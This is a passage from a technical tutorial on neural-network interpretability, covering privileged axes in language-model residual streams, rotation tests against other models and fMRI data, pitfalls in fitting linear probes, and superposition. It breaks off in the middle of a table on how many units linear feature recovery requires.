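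All this applies directly to the MLP neurons in language models, which each pass through a nonlinear function before the mixing step. The mixed output is added to the residual stream, the running vector that collects the results of each transformer layer. The entries of the residual stream don't each pass through a nonlinear function. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices that could absorb any rotation, so its axes ought to be arbitrary.

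*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the residual stream's axes were special in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the dimensions and no dimension would stand out. Instead, 20 to 60 dimensions in a typical layer had extreme values. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

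To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues then removed the slight dependence on axes in the model's normalisation step, but the extreme values remained. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. It performed just as well, but the extreme values now appeared along the axes used in the computations instead of those of the stream. This made rounding error an unlikely cause and left Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, as the main candidate.

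Adam updates each weight $w_i$ by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, $\eta$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because each weight has its own divisor, the axes matter. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent steps along (−3, −1) whatever the axes. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it goes along (−1, −1). If the same calculation runs in axes rotated by 45 degrees, Adam's step goes along (−1, 0) in the original axes.

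Caples and Neuhaus confirmed the suspicion for one small model in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

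Adam also seems to work better with the usual axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that it trained transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. Other optimisers might leave the residual axes arbitrary. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simple model, the product of two matrices, in which the updates of gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo do not depend on the choice of axes. Comparing language models trained with these optimisers to ones trained with Adam would help test this.

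### The rotation test

Extreme values show that an axis is unusual, but not that it carries information. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate two claims about information. One is that independently trained systems converge on the same axes, which researchers can test without deciding what any axis means. The other is that axes line up with interpretable features. The same procedure tests both claims using different targets, which can be another network's units, the activity of small brain regions, or a list of feature values.

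1. Present the same inputs to the network and the target, record both sets of responses, and split the inputs into training, validation and test sets.
2. On the training set, find the unit $u(j)$ whose activation correlates most strongly with each target dimension $j$. A negative correlation counts as much as a positive one, so record its sign $\sigma_j$.
3. On the test set, compute the average correlation over the $d$ target dimensions:

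$$s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j\,\rho\big(h_{u(j)},\, y_j\big).$$

4. Rotate the layer and repeat the matching and scoring. A random rotation $Q$ consists of turns within separate planes, and $Q^{\alpha}$ makes each turn by a fraction $\alpha$ of its full angle. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 therefore moves the axes smoothly from the native basis, in which each axis is a unit, to a random one.
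5. Search for the rotation with the highest score. De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent on the training set, chose the stopping point on the validation set and reported the score on the test set.

Repeating the matching after each rotation is essential. Otherwise, a rotation would lower the score just by moving the chosen units, even in a layer with arbitrary axes.

A layer that encodes 1,024 independent features in 1,024 units illustrates what the possible results mean. The target is the list of all the features, and the scores assume unlimited data.

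| How the layer encodes the features | Random | Native | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| one feature per unit | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| each unit mixes four features equally | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1 |
| features along random directions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| every feature spread evenly over all units | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1 |

The random score is above zero because, among 1,024 axes, one will line up slightly with any given feature by chance. If the native score equals the random score, the axes are arbitrary for this target. If the native score equals the optimal score and both are above random, the axes are fully canonical, meaning no rotation would match the target better. If the native score is between random and optimal, the axes are partially canonical. The native score can also fall below random, as in the last row, when a code spreads features more evenly than chance would.

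For a single feature, the optimal score equals the correlation that the best linear probe reaches, because some rotation aligns an axis with the probe's direction. The gap between the native and optimal scores measures how much a single-neuron readout understates what is linearly accessible. With several target dimensions, the optimal score can be lower than what the best linear probes reach, because the axes must stay at right angles.

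### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the test on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three used the Mamba architecture. For the whole-sentence results, the researchers averaged activations over the words. They left out the first token because its activations were orders of magnitude larger than the others in most models and had inflated the results.

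They first compared a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy of itself trained from a different random start. On 627 sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The average drop was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. The retrained copy had a higher native correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as the others. The effect therefore does not depend on the two models having the same architecture.

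The brain comparison used fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences in two experiments. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and the study used voxels in areas that respond selectively to language. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. Again, the correlation fell for all 12 models.

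These correlations are very low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the selected voxels, the most reliable fifth, responses to the same sentences in different sessions correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average. The effect in the second experiment also becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches. De Varda and colleagues trace this to an oddity in the later layers of the largest GPT-2 model.

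The third set of targets consisted of linguistic features.

| Feature | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether an invented word has a well-formed ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| whether a category fits, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| how strongly a word evokes each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
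| how pleasant, arousing and controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The grammar row is an average over 12 kinds of sentence, and the effect was significant for eight of them. The effect tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for contrasts purely in sentence structure.

The native basis scored far below the optimum for both the linguistic features and the model comparisons. Because the search chose a different rotation for each task, while the model has only one set of axes, De Varda and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to all 16 feature tasks together. No score changed by more than 0.015. A single rotation can therefore contain directions that match all these features, but those directions mostly do not coincide with the units. The shortfall was smaller for the brain data, where the native score across all language voxels was about a third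 of the way from random to optimal in both experiments.

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear probes for the linguistic features and measured the kurtosis of the probes' weights. High kurtosis means that a few units have most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than in random rotations. Kurtosis does not measure how few units would be enough to decode a feature; that would take a k-sparse probe. They suggest that concentrated readouts might reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

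To find out when the axes become special, they followed pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training data. Before training, the gap between native and random axes averaged 0.003 and was not significant. It grew in all five model sizes, mostly after about 60 billion tokens, and averaged 0.014 by the end of training. Training therefore contributes much more to the gap than architecture does.

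The Adam optimizer may explain this. It scales the updates to each MLP output weight separately, and these weights determine how much each MLP neuron adds to each residual dimension. A dimension that gets most of its input from a few neurons could take on their response patterns. De Varda and colleagues propose testing this in future work.

The consistency across models and targets suggests that residual axes are not completely arbitrary, but the effect is small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance and one of 0.25 for about 6%, so reading single residual units reveals little more than reading random directions.

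### Stronger effects in vision and hearing

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for special axes in brains and in networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native basis in these systems is much closer to the optimum than in language models.

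De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse of the same units, because a single activation vector has to support word forms, syntax, meaning and reasoning at once. I would first rule out a simpler explanation based on the type of layer. Convolutional networks apply elementwise nonlinear functions throughout, but no such function acts on a language model's residual stream, so the comparison changes both the type of layer and the type of data. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the two effects.

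The missing nonlinearity cannot be the whole explanation, however. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain responses to images from the outputs of various vision networks, using only the units with the largest weights. In some vision transformers, whose outputs have no elementwise nonlinearity, small sets of units predicted the responses much better than equally small sets taken after randomly rotating the outputs. Among networks with the same architecture, those trained without labels or on image–caption pairs had more specialised units than those trained to classify images.

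The rotation test's scoring rule can mislead when comparing different networks. It matches each target unit to the most similar unit in the other layer, and several target units can share a match, so a layer with many units looks similar to almost any other layer. Suppose layers X and Y have three units each, all six uncorrelated, and layer Z contains copies of all six. Best-match scoring gives both X and Y a score of 1 with Z, even though X and Y have nothing in common.

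Khosla and Williams designed the soft matching distance to avoid this. With $N_x$ and $N_y$ units in the two layers, the corresponding correlation score is

$$s_{\text{soft}} = \max_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho(x_i, y_j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y}, \quad P_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Every unit on each side has an equal share of matching weight, all of which must be assigned. The copies of Y's units in Z therefore lower Z's similarity score with X to 0.5. If the layers are the same size, the method reduces to finding the best one-to-one pairing. Best-match scoring is less of a problem within a rotation test, because the native and rotated versions of a layer have the same number of units.

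Khosla and Williams used this score to compare image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training data. Alignment was always highest in the native basis and fell steadily as they rotated one network's representation. The score also separated brain regions that a linear prediction had ranked alike. Object classifiers were closest to the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) found the same pattern with another axis-sensitive measure.

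Brown and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starts do not converge on one basis. Even after the best one-to-one pairing of neurons, the match was far from perfect and barely improved in wider networks. Except in the narrowest networks, it was lower than the match between two untrained networks. This seems to conflict with Khosla and Williams's result, but they tested whether trained networks match better than rotated copies of themselves do, which is a much weaker requirement than a shared basis. Both results can hold if the axes agree somewhat more than chance and many different sets of axes work well.

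### Privileged axes and the choice of tool

A privileged axis can stand for several features. In the layer where each unit mixes four features equally, every unit correlates at 0.50 with each of its four features, while a typical random direction correlates at about 0.03 with any of them. These axes are strongly privileged, yet every unit is polysemantic, and the best guess of a feature from one unit is right only 69% of the time. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that the axes are arbitrary, and a successful rotation test doesn't justify giving a neuron a one-word label.

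A linear probe on the whole layer is the right tool for testing whether the layer makes a feature linearly accessible. This holds whether or not the axes are privileged, because rotation does not affect the probe. Neuron-level tools suit questions about the units themselves, such as which few neurons to switch off in an experiment or whether two networks have developed similar detectors. They are best justified for MLP activations and for convolutional layers with elementwise nonlinearities. In the residual stream, the large gap between native and optimal scores is a reason to study directions instead of neurons.

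Anyone who reports an informative neuron can run a small version of the rotation test as a control. They would apply several random rotations to the layer, choose the best axis each time on the same training data used to choose the neuron, and score it on the same test data. If the rotated axes do as well as the neuron, the score reflects the layer as a whole and gives no reason to single out that neuron.

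## Fitting a linear probe to the whole layer

Rotating a layer does not change how well the best possible linear probe can read it. But researchers have to estimate the probe's weights from limited examples, usually after some preprocessing. Several common choices in this process can make the probe miss a feature even when the layer's encoding of it is perfectly linear.

### Two objectives and a penalty

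For a numerical feature, the usual probe is ridge regression. Given $n$ examples with activation vectors $h_i$ and feature values $y_i$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability $p_i$ and minimises the log-loss plus the same penalty:

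$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i + b)}}, \qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

When a layer has more units than there are examples, some weighted sum of the units fits almost any set of labels perfectly, so a perfect training score is not evidence that the layer encodes the labels. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no solution, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss.

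A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the least-squares prediction by different amounts along the layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If a component has variance $v$, ridge multiplies its contribution to the prediction by $v/(v+\lambda)$. This barely changes the contributions of high-variance components but shrinks those of low-variance components towards zero.

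### A feature in a small difference

Suppose two units both carry a strong signal $u$ and a weak trace of the feature $s$, where $u$ and $s$ are independent and have a variance of 1:

$$h_1 = u + 0.1s, \qquad h_2 = u - 0.1s.$$

Each unit's correlation with $s$ has a magnitude of about 0.1, so either unit alone accounts for about 1% of the feature's variance. But $h_1 - h_2 = 0.2s$, so a probe with weights of 5 and −5 recovers $s$ exactly.

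Researchers often reduce a layer to its top principal components before fitting a probe, to save computation or to need fewer examples. In this layer, the top component is the sum of the two units, with a variance of 2, and the other is their difference, with a variance of 0.02. Keeping only the top component retains 99% of the variance but deletes $s$ completely, because the method chooses components without regard to the feature. If the probe's score jumps when the researcher keeps more components, that suggests the reduction had removed information about the feature.

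A strong penalty has nearly the same effect. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge multiplies the prediction of $s$ by 0.02/1.02, and R² falls from 1 to 0.04. The same penalty leaves an R² of 0.89 for $u$. With unlimited data, the shrunken predictions of $s$ are proportional to $s$, so their correlation with it stays at 1. A high correlation with a low R² therefore suggests that the penalty is too strong.

Features like $s$ are also sensitive to noise. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each unit would lower the best R² for $s$ to 0.67 but would barely change it for $u$.

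### Too few examples

Now take a layer with 4,096 normally distributed units and a feature with a variance of 1. The best linear probe has an R² of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is noise that no weighted sum of the units can predict. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for the expected squared error of least squares on new examples. With $d$ units and at least $d+2$ examples, when the probe uses every unit, it is

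$$\text{noise} \times \left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

With 5,000 examples, this comes to 0.2 × (1 + 4,096/903), or about 1.11, so R² is −0.11. The probe does worse than always guessing the average, even though the layer encodes most of the feature linearly. With 50,000 examples, R² is 0.78.

| Examples | Least squares, training R² | Least squares, test R² | Ridge with the best penalty, test R² |
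|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 4,100 | 1.00 | −272 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The first row and the ridge column assume that the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The ridge figures also use an approximation that works well for large layers.

Least squares does better with 1,000 examples than with 5,000. When there are fewer examples than units, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the first row uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. When there are almost as many examples as units, few such sets remain, and fitting the noise takes very large weights. Belkin and colleagues report that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes this peak in the error, a result they credit to Hastie and colleagues.

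Real activations are not normally distributed, but least squares is unlikely to do much better on them than on normal inputs. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that if the true relationship is linear with constant noise, the extra error from estimating the weights is at least noise × $d/(n-d+1)$ for any distribution of the inputs. This bound is almost the same as the figure for normal inputs.

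When a probe has too few training examples, it scores much higher on the training data than on the test data, and its test score keeps rising as the researcher adds examples.

### Choosing the penalty

The standard way to choose $\lambda$ is cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the researcher splits the training data into five parts, fits the probe on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. After doing this for a range of penalties, usually spaced by powers of ten, they keep the value with the best average score and refit the probe on all the training data. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range was too narrow. Near-duplicates, such as sentences built from one template, should stay in the same part, because otherwise the probe can raise its score by memorising them.

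Each layer and each network needs its own search for $\lambda$, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 100. The choice of $\lambda$ can change a study's conclusions. In one vision study, a cross-validated penalty raised an untrained network's R² from 0.33 to 0.66. Control tasks, which a later section covers, also need their own search.

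### Choices that bring the axes back

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotationally invariant. Rotating the weights along with the inputs changes neither the probe's outputs nor the sum of squared weights, so the best weights rotate with the inputs. Ridge regression and least squares are rotationally invariant for the same reason.

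An L1 penalty on a linear probe's weights, $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, depends on how a feature is spread across units, even when an L2 penalty stays the same. If a feature equals one unit's activation, reading it takes a single weight of 1. If a rotation spreads the feature evenly over 1,024 units, reading it takes 1,024 weights of magnitude 1/32. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 32. An L1 probe can therefore do badly on a distributed code that an L2 probe reads well.

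When the code is axis-aligned, the L1 penalty has a large advantage. Ng trained logistic regression on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. As irrelevant inputs were added, the error stayed low with an L1 penalty but rapidly approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing, with an L2 penalty. Ng also proved that the number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant method, it grows at least linearly in the worst case.

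According to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), a rotation invariant method has to be equally good at finding every rotated version of a solution, so it cannot be especially good at finding the sparse one. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) describes a proof that noise can still mislead these methods in linear regression when examples outnumber input dimensions, and extends the result to logistic regression. An L1 penalty makes sense for testing whether a few neurons carry a feature, but L2 is the safer default for testing whether the layer encodes it linearly at all.

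Other steps tie the probe to the units less visibly:

- Rescaling each unit to the same variance has no effect on least squares, because the weights adjust to compensate. With a penalty, it changes how much each direction shrinks, in a way that depends on the axes. It can still be sensible in a residual stream, where a few dimensions have extreme values. 
- Dropping units with low variance or extreme values removes whatever part of a distributed feature they carried.
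- Training with Adam and stopping early leaves a trace of the axes, since Adam's steps depend on them. If training runs until an L2-penalised probe converges, the optimiser makes no difference.

Dividing the whole activation vector by one number avoids the problem. Whitening, which rescales the principal components rather than the units to equal variance, also avoids it. In the example with $u$ and $s$, whitening raises the R² for $s$ at $\lambda = 1$ from 0.04 to 0.75. However, it also amplifies components that contain only noise.

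A rotationally invariant step can still remove information. Keeping only the top principal components deleted $s$, even though, as Ng points out, this step is rotationally invariant unless the researcher rescales the inputs first.

### Where to read and what to predict

A language model produces an activation vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher must pick one position or combine several. In most current language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "the film was long but wonderful", no probe on the activations at "long" can use the word "wonderful".

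Averaging over all positions avoids the need to pick one, but it can obscure a feature that appears at a single token. If a probe reaches an R² of 0.8 at the one informative token in a 20-token sentence, and the noise at each token is independent, averaging shrinks the signal by a factor of 20 but the noise by only about 4.5, so R² falls to 0.17. If all 20 tokens carried the feature equally, averaging would instead raise R² to 0.99. Comparing the probe's R² on the average with its R² at a few single positions shows which case applies.

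Some features need a probe with more than one output. If a layer places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, a linear probe that predicts the day's number, from 0 to 6, reaches an R² of only 0.66, because days 6 and 0 are adjacent on the circle but their numbers are far apart. A probe with two outputs, for the sine and cosine of the day's angle, recovers the position perfectly. So does a softmax probe that treats the days as seven categories. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that any feature a transformer reads out through a linear map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts, but that subspace can have several dimensions.

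Rare features cause a different problem, because accuracy can hide how well a probe separates the classes. Suppose 1% of inputs have the feature, and the probe's weighted sum averages two standard deviations higher for them than for the rest. If the sums are normally distributed within each group, the AUROC is 0.92. But a well-fitted logistic probe that labels inputs positive when the probability exceeds 50% detects only 10% of the positives. Its accuracy is 99.05%, compared with 99% for labelling every input negative. Moving the threshold to halfway between the two averages raises the detection rate to 84%, but only about one in twenty positive labels is then correct. Only the threshold changes between these results, while the activations and the probe's direction stay the same, so a study of rare features should report AUROC, or precision and recall at a stated threshold, as well as accuracy.

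### The decoding direction and the encoding direction

Even when a probe works, its weights can be misleading about where the layer stores the feature. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why this happens with brain recordings. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The same mathematics applies to artificial neurons.

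They distinguish the activation pattern $a$, the direction in which the activations move when the feature changes, from the extraction filter $w$, the weights that best decode it. If the activations are $h = a s + \text{noise}$, with the noise uncorrelated with $s$, then

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} a, \qquad a \propto \Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter has to pick up the feature and also cancel everything else that varies along the same direction. The two directions coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions. They also coincide in special cases such as the $u$ and $s$ example, where the other signal happens to be at right angles to the pattern.

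In one of their examples, the average activations of two units are (1.5, 0) for one class and (−1.5, 0) for the other. The second unit by itself carries no information about the class. But the units are negatively correlated within each class, so the second unit helps cancel the first's fluctuations. The best linear classifier gives the second unit twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first unit alone.

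Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly identifies the first unit. For least squares, this amounts to computing each unit's covariance with the feature. The pattern's reliability depends on the probe, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution when the decoder performs badly. A weight near zero is also poor evidence that a unit carries no information about the feature. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that a penalty can remove an informative input when others are enough for decoding.

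This explains how logistic probes differ from the difference of means, another popular way to find a feature's direction. The difference of means is the average activation vector when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent, which gives the pattern. Logistic regression fits a filter. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, a threshold along the difference of means classifies 93% of cases correctly, and one along the best filter classifies 99% correctly. The difference of means can therefore understate how much information is linearly accessible.

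The difference of means can also be noisy. In the $u$ and $s$ example, let $s$ be +1 or −1. With unlimited data, the difference of means recovers $s$ perfectly. With 1,000 examples, the average of $u$ will differ slightly between the classes by chance. Because $u$ is much stronger than $s$, a typical chance difference cuts the readout's correlation with $s$ to about 0.30. Least squares recovers $s$ exactly from a handful of examples.

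For changing a network's behaviour, the pattern is usually the better choice. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They penalised the classifier for relying on a "background" direction, which they chose by maximising

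$$R^2(v)\, V(v)^{\gamma},$$

where $R^2(v)$ measures how well direction $v$ predicts the background and $V(v)$ is the variance of the activations along it. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the least-squares probe, $\gamma = 1$ gives the difference of means, and very large values give the top principal component. With the least-squares direction, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with $\gamma$, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined.

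Deleting a probe's direction also does not delete the feature. In the two-unit example from Haufe and colleagues, a new probe still reaches 90% accuracy after the best filter's direction is removed from the activations. Removing the difference-of-means direction instead leaves only the uninformative second unit, and accuracy drops to 50%.

The difference of means has a weakness too, because it includes anything else that differs between the two groups. If the positive reviews in a dataset are longer than the negative ones, the direction will mix sentiment with length. Fel and colleagues avoided this by estimating the background direction from images that showed the same birds on both backgrounds.

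### A fitting procedure

1. Set aside a test set, then fit the probe on a quarter, half and all of the remaining data. If the test score is still rising at the end, report it as a lower bound. The extra error of least squares roughly halves when a large training set doubles, which gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. In the 4,096-unit example, R² is 0.76 with 25,000 examples and 0.78 with 50,000, so another gain of the same size would bring it to the true value of about 0.80.
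2. Choose an L2 penalty by cross-validation at each training-set size, over several powers of ten. Report correlation alongside R², or AUROC alongside log-loss, so that excessive shrinkage is visible. Repeat the fit without any rescaling or reduction to principal components, if the number of examples allows it.
3. Repeat this for several layers and token positions. As with single neurons, choose the best combination on validation data and score it on the test set. Publishing the scores for every combination lets readers see whether the feature is widely accessible or only appears in one place.
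4. Give an interval for the score. Changing the random seed of the probe alone reveals little, because an L2-penalised linear probe has only one solution. Different splits of the data show how much the score depends on the examples, although the splits overlap and their spread can understate the uncertainty. For a claim about an architecture or a training method, the interval has to cover several networks trained from different seeds.

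## When a layer holds more features than it has neurons

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them along overlapping directions. Even the best possible linear probe can then make large errors. More data or a weaker penalty can fix a probe that fails because of how it was fitted, but neither removes these errors. Superposition is therefore a common explanation for features that are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

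### Overlapping directions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to reconstruct five features after passing them through two units. When the features were nearly always nonzero, the networks stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

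A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. If features use these nearly perpendicular directions, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter some of it out.

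Superposition and rotation both produce polysemantic neurons, but only superposition makes the feature directions overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) therefore define a set of features as being in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can still recover each feature with an R² of at least $1-\varepsilon$. They call the superposition linear for features that a linear decoder can recover this accurately, and non-linear for those that need a more complicated decoder.

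Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated features, also appear in layers with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which random initial weights happened to assign several features to the same neuron, and training preserved the arrangement. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

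### Three features in two units

Take three features whose values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are never negative, with at most two of them active at once. A layer with two units stores them along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad h = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + x_3 a_3.$$

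The code is linear by construction. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and every activation vector lies in the wedge between its two active features (or on an edge, if only one is active). Within a wedge, only one combination of the two neighbouring directions produces a given point, so a decoder that finds the wedge can work out all three values exactly. One way to do this is to read the activation along each feature's own direction and subtract the smallest reading:

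$$r_i = a_i \cdot h, \qquad x_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(r_i - \min(r_1, r_2, r_3)\big).$$

This decoder is nonlinear because it takes a minimum, and no linear decoder can recover all three features exactly. A perfect linear probe for the first feature would have to be unaffected by the other two, so its weight vector would have to be at right angles to both $a_2$ and $a_3$. The only such vector in the plane is the zero vector. In matrix terms, a linear decoder $B$ would need $B^\top A$ to equal the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3, but $B^\top A$ has rank at most 2 because the layer has only two units.

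The inputs (0.8, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0) have different values for the first feature but give the same reading, $r_1$. Each active feature subtracts half its value from the readings of the other two, so $r_1$ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the first input and 0.3 for the second. The smallest readings are −0.9 for the first input and −0.15 for the second. Subtracting each from $r_1$ and multiplying by 2/3 gives the correct values of 0.8 and 0.3.

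Adding the same amount to all three features leaves $h$ unchanged, so a linear probe can recover the differences between the features but not their total. If each pair is equally likely to be active, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear probe reaches an R² of 0.83, however many examples it is trained on.

The nonlinear decoder also works only if at most two features are active at once. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) produce the same activations, so no decoder can tell them apart.

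### Low R² with high AUROC

A linear probe can fail to recover a feature's value and still be very good at detecting whether the feature is present. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two yes-or-no features in one unit, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If each feature is independently active with probability $p$, the best linear probe has an R² of exactly 0.5 for either one, whatever the value of $p$. A decoder that applies ReLU to $h$ for the first feature and to $-h$ for the second reaches

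$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01.

If the researcher only wants to know whether the first feature is active, they can answer "yes" when $h$ exceeds 0.5. This rule is wrong only when both features are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. The readout's AUROC is 0.995, so the same linear readout looks poor or excellent depending on which score is used.

The difference can be much larger in a wide layer. A bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the best linear probes for $m$ uncorrelated features of equal variance have an average R² of at most $d/m$, where $d$ is the number of units. For one million features in 4,096 units, the limit is about 0.004.

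But suppose those million features are yes-or-no, with random directions, and a random 100 of them are active at a time. Reading along a feature's own direction gives about 1 if it is active and about 0 if it isn't, with interference of standard deviation $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16. The AUROC is above 0.999. A threshold of 0.75 misses about five of the 100 active features and produces about one false alarm among all the others. R² is tiny because each feature is so rare that its variance, 0.0001, is much smaller than the variance of the interference. A low R² alone is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a linear probe for a rare feature has failed.

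### How many units linear recovery takes

The toy-model research treated linear representation as making features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separated linear representation from linear accessibility and asked how many units each requires. Their setting has $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most $k$ are active at once. (This $k$ differs from the one in "k-sparse probe", which counts units.) A decoder must recover every feature to within $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input.

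About $k \log(m/k)$ units are enough for a nonlinear decoder, according to results from compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing mostly-zero signals from few measurements. From all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This choice is exactly right if the layer keeps different sparse inputs far enough apart, as random directions very probably do. In the three-unit-vector example, choosing the non-negative list with the smallest sum amounts to subtracting the smallest reading.

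Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoders need far more units. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the requirement grows almost with the square of the number of active features:

| Decoder | Order of units | With $m$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| nonlinear, enough | $k \log(m/k)$ | 920 |
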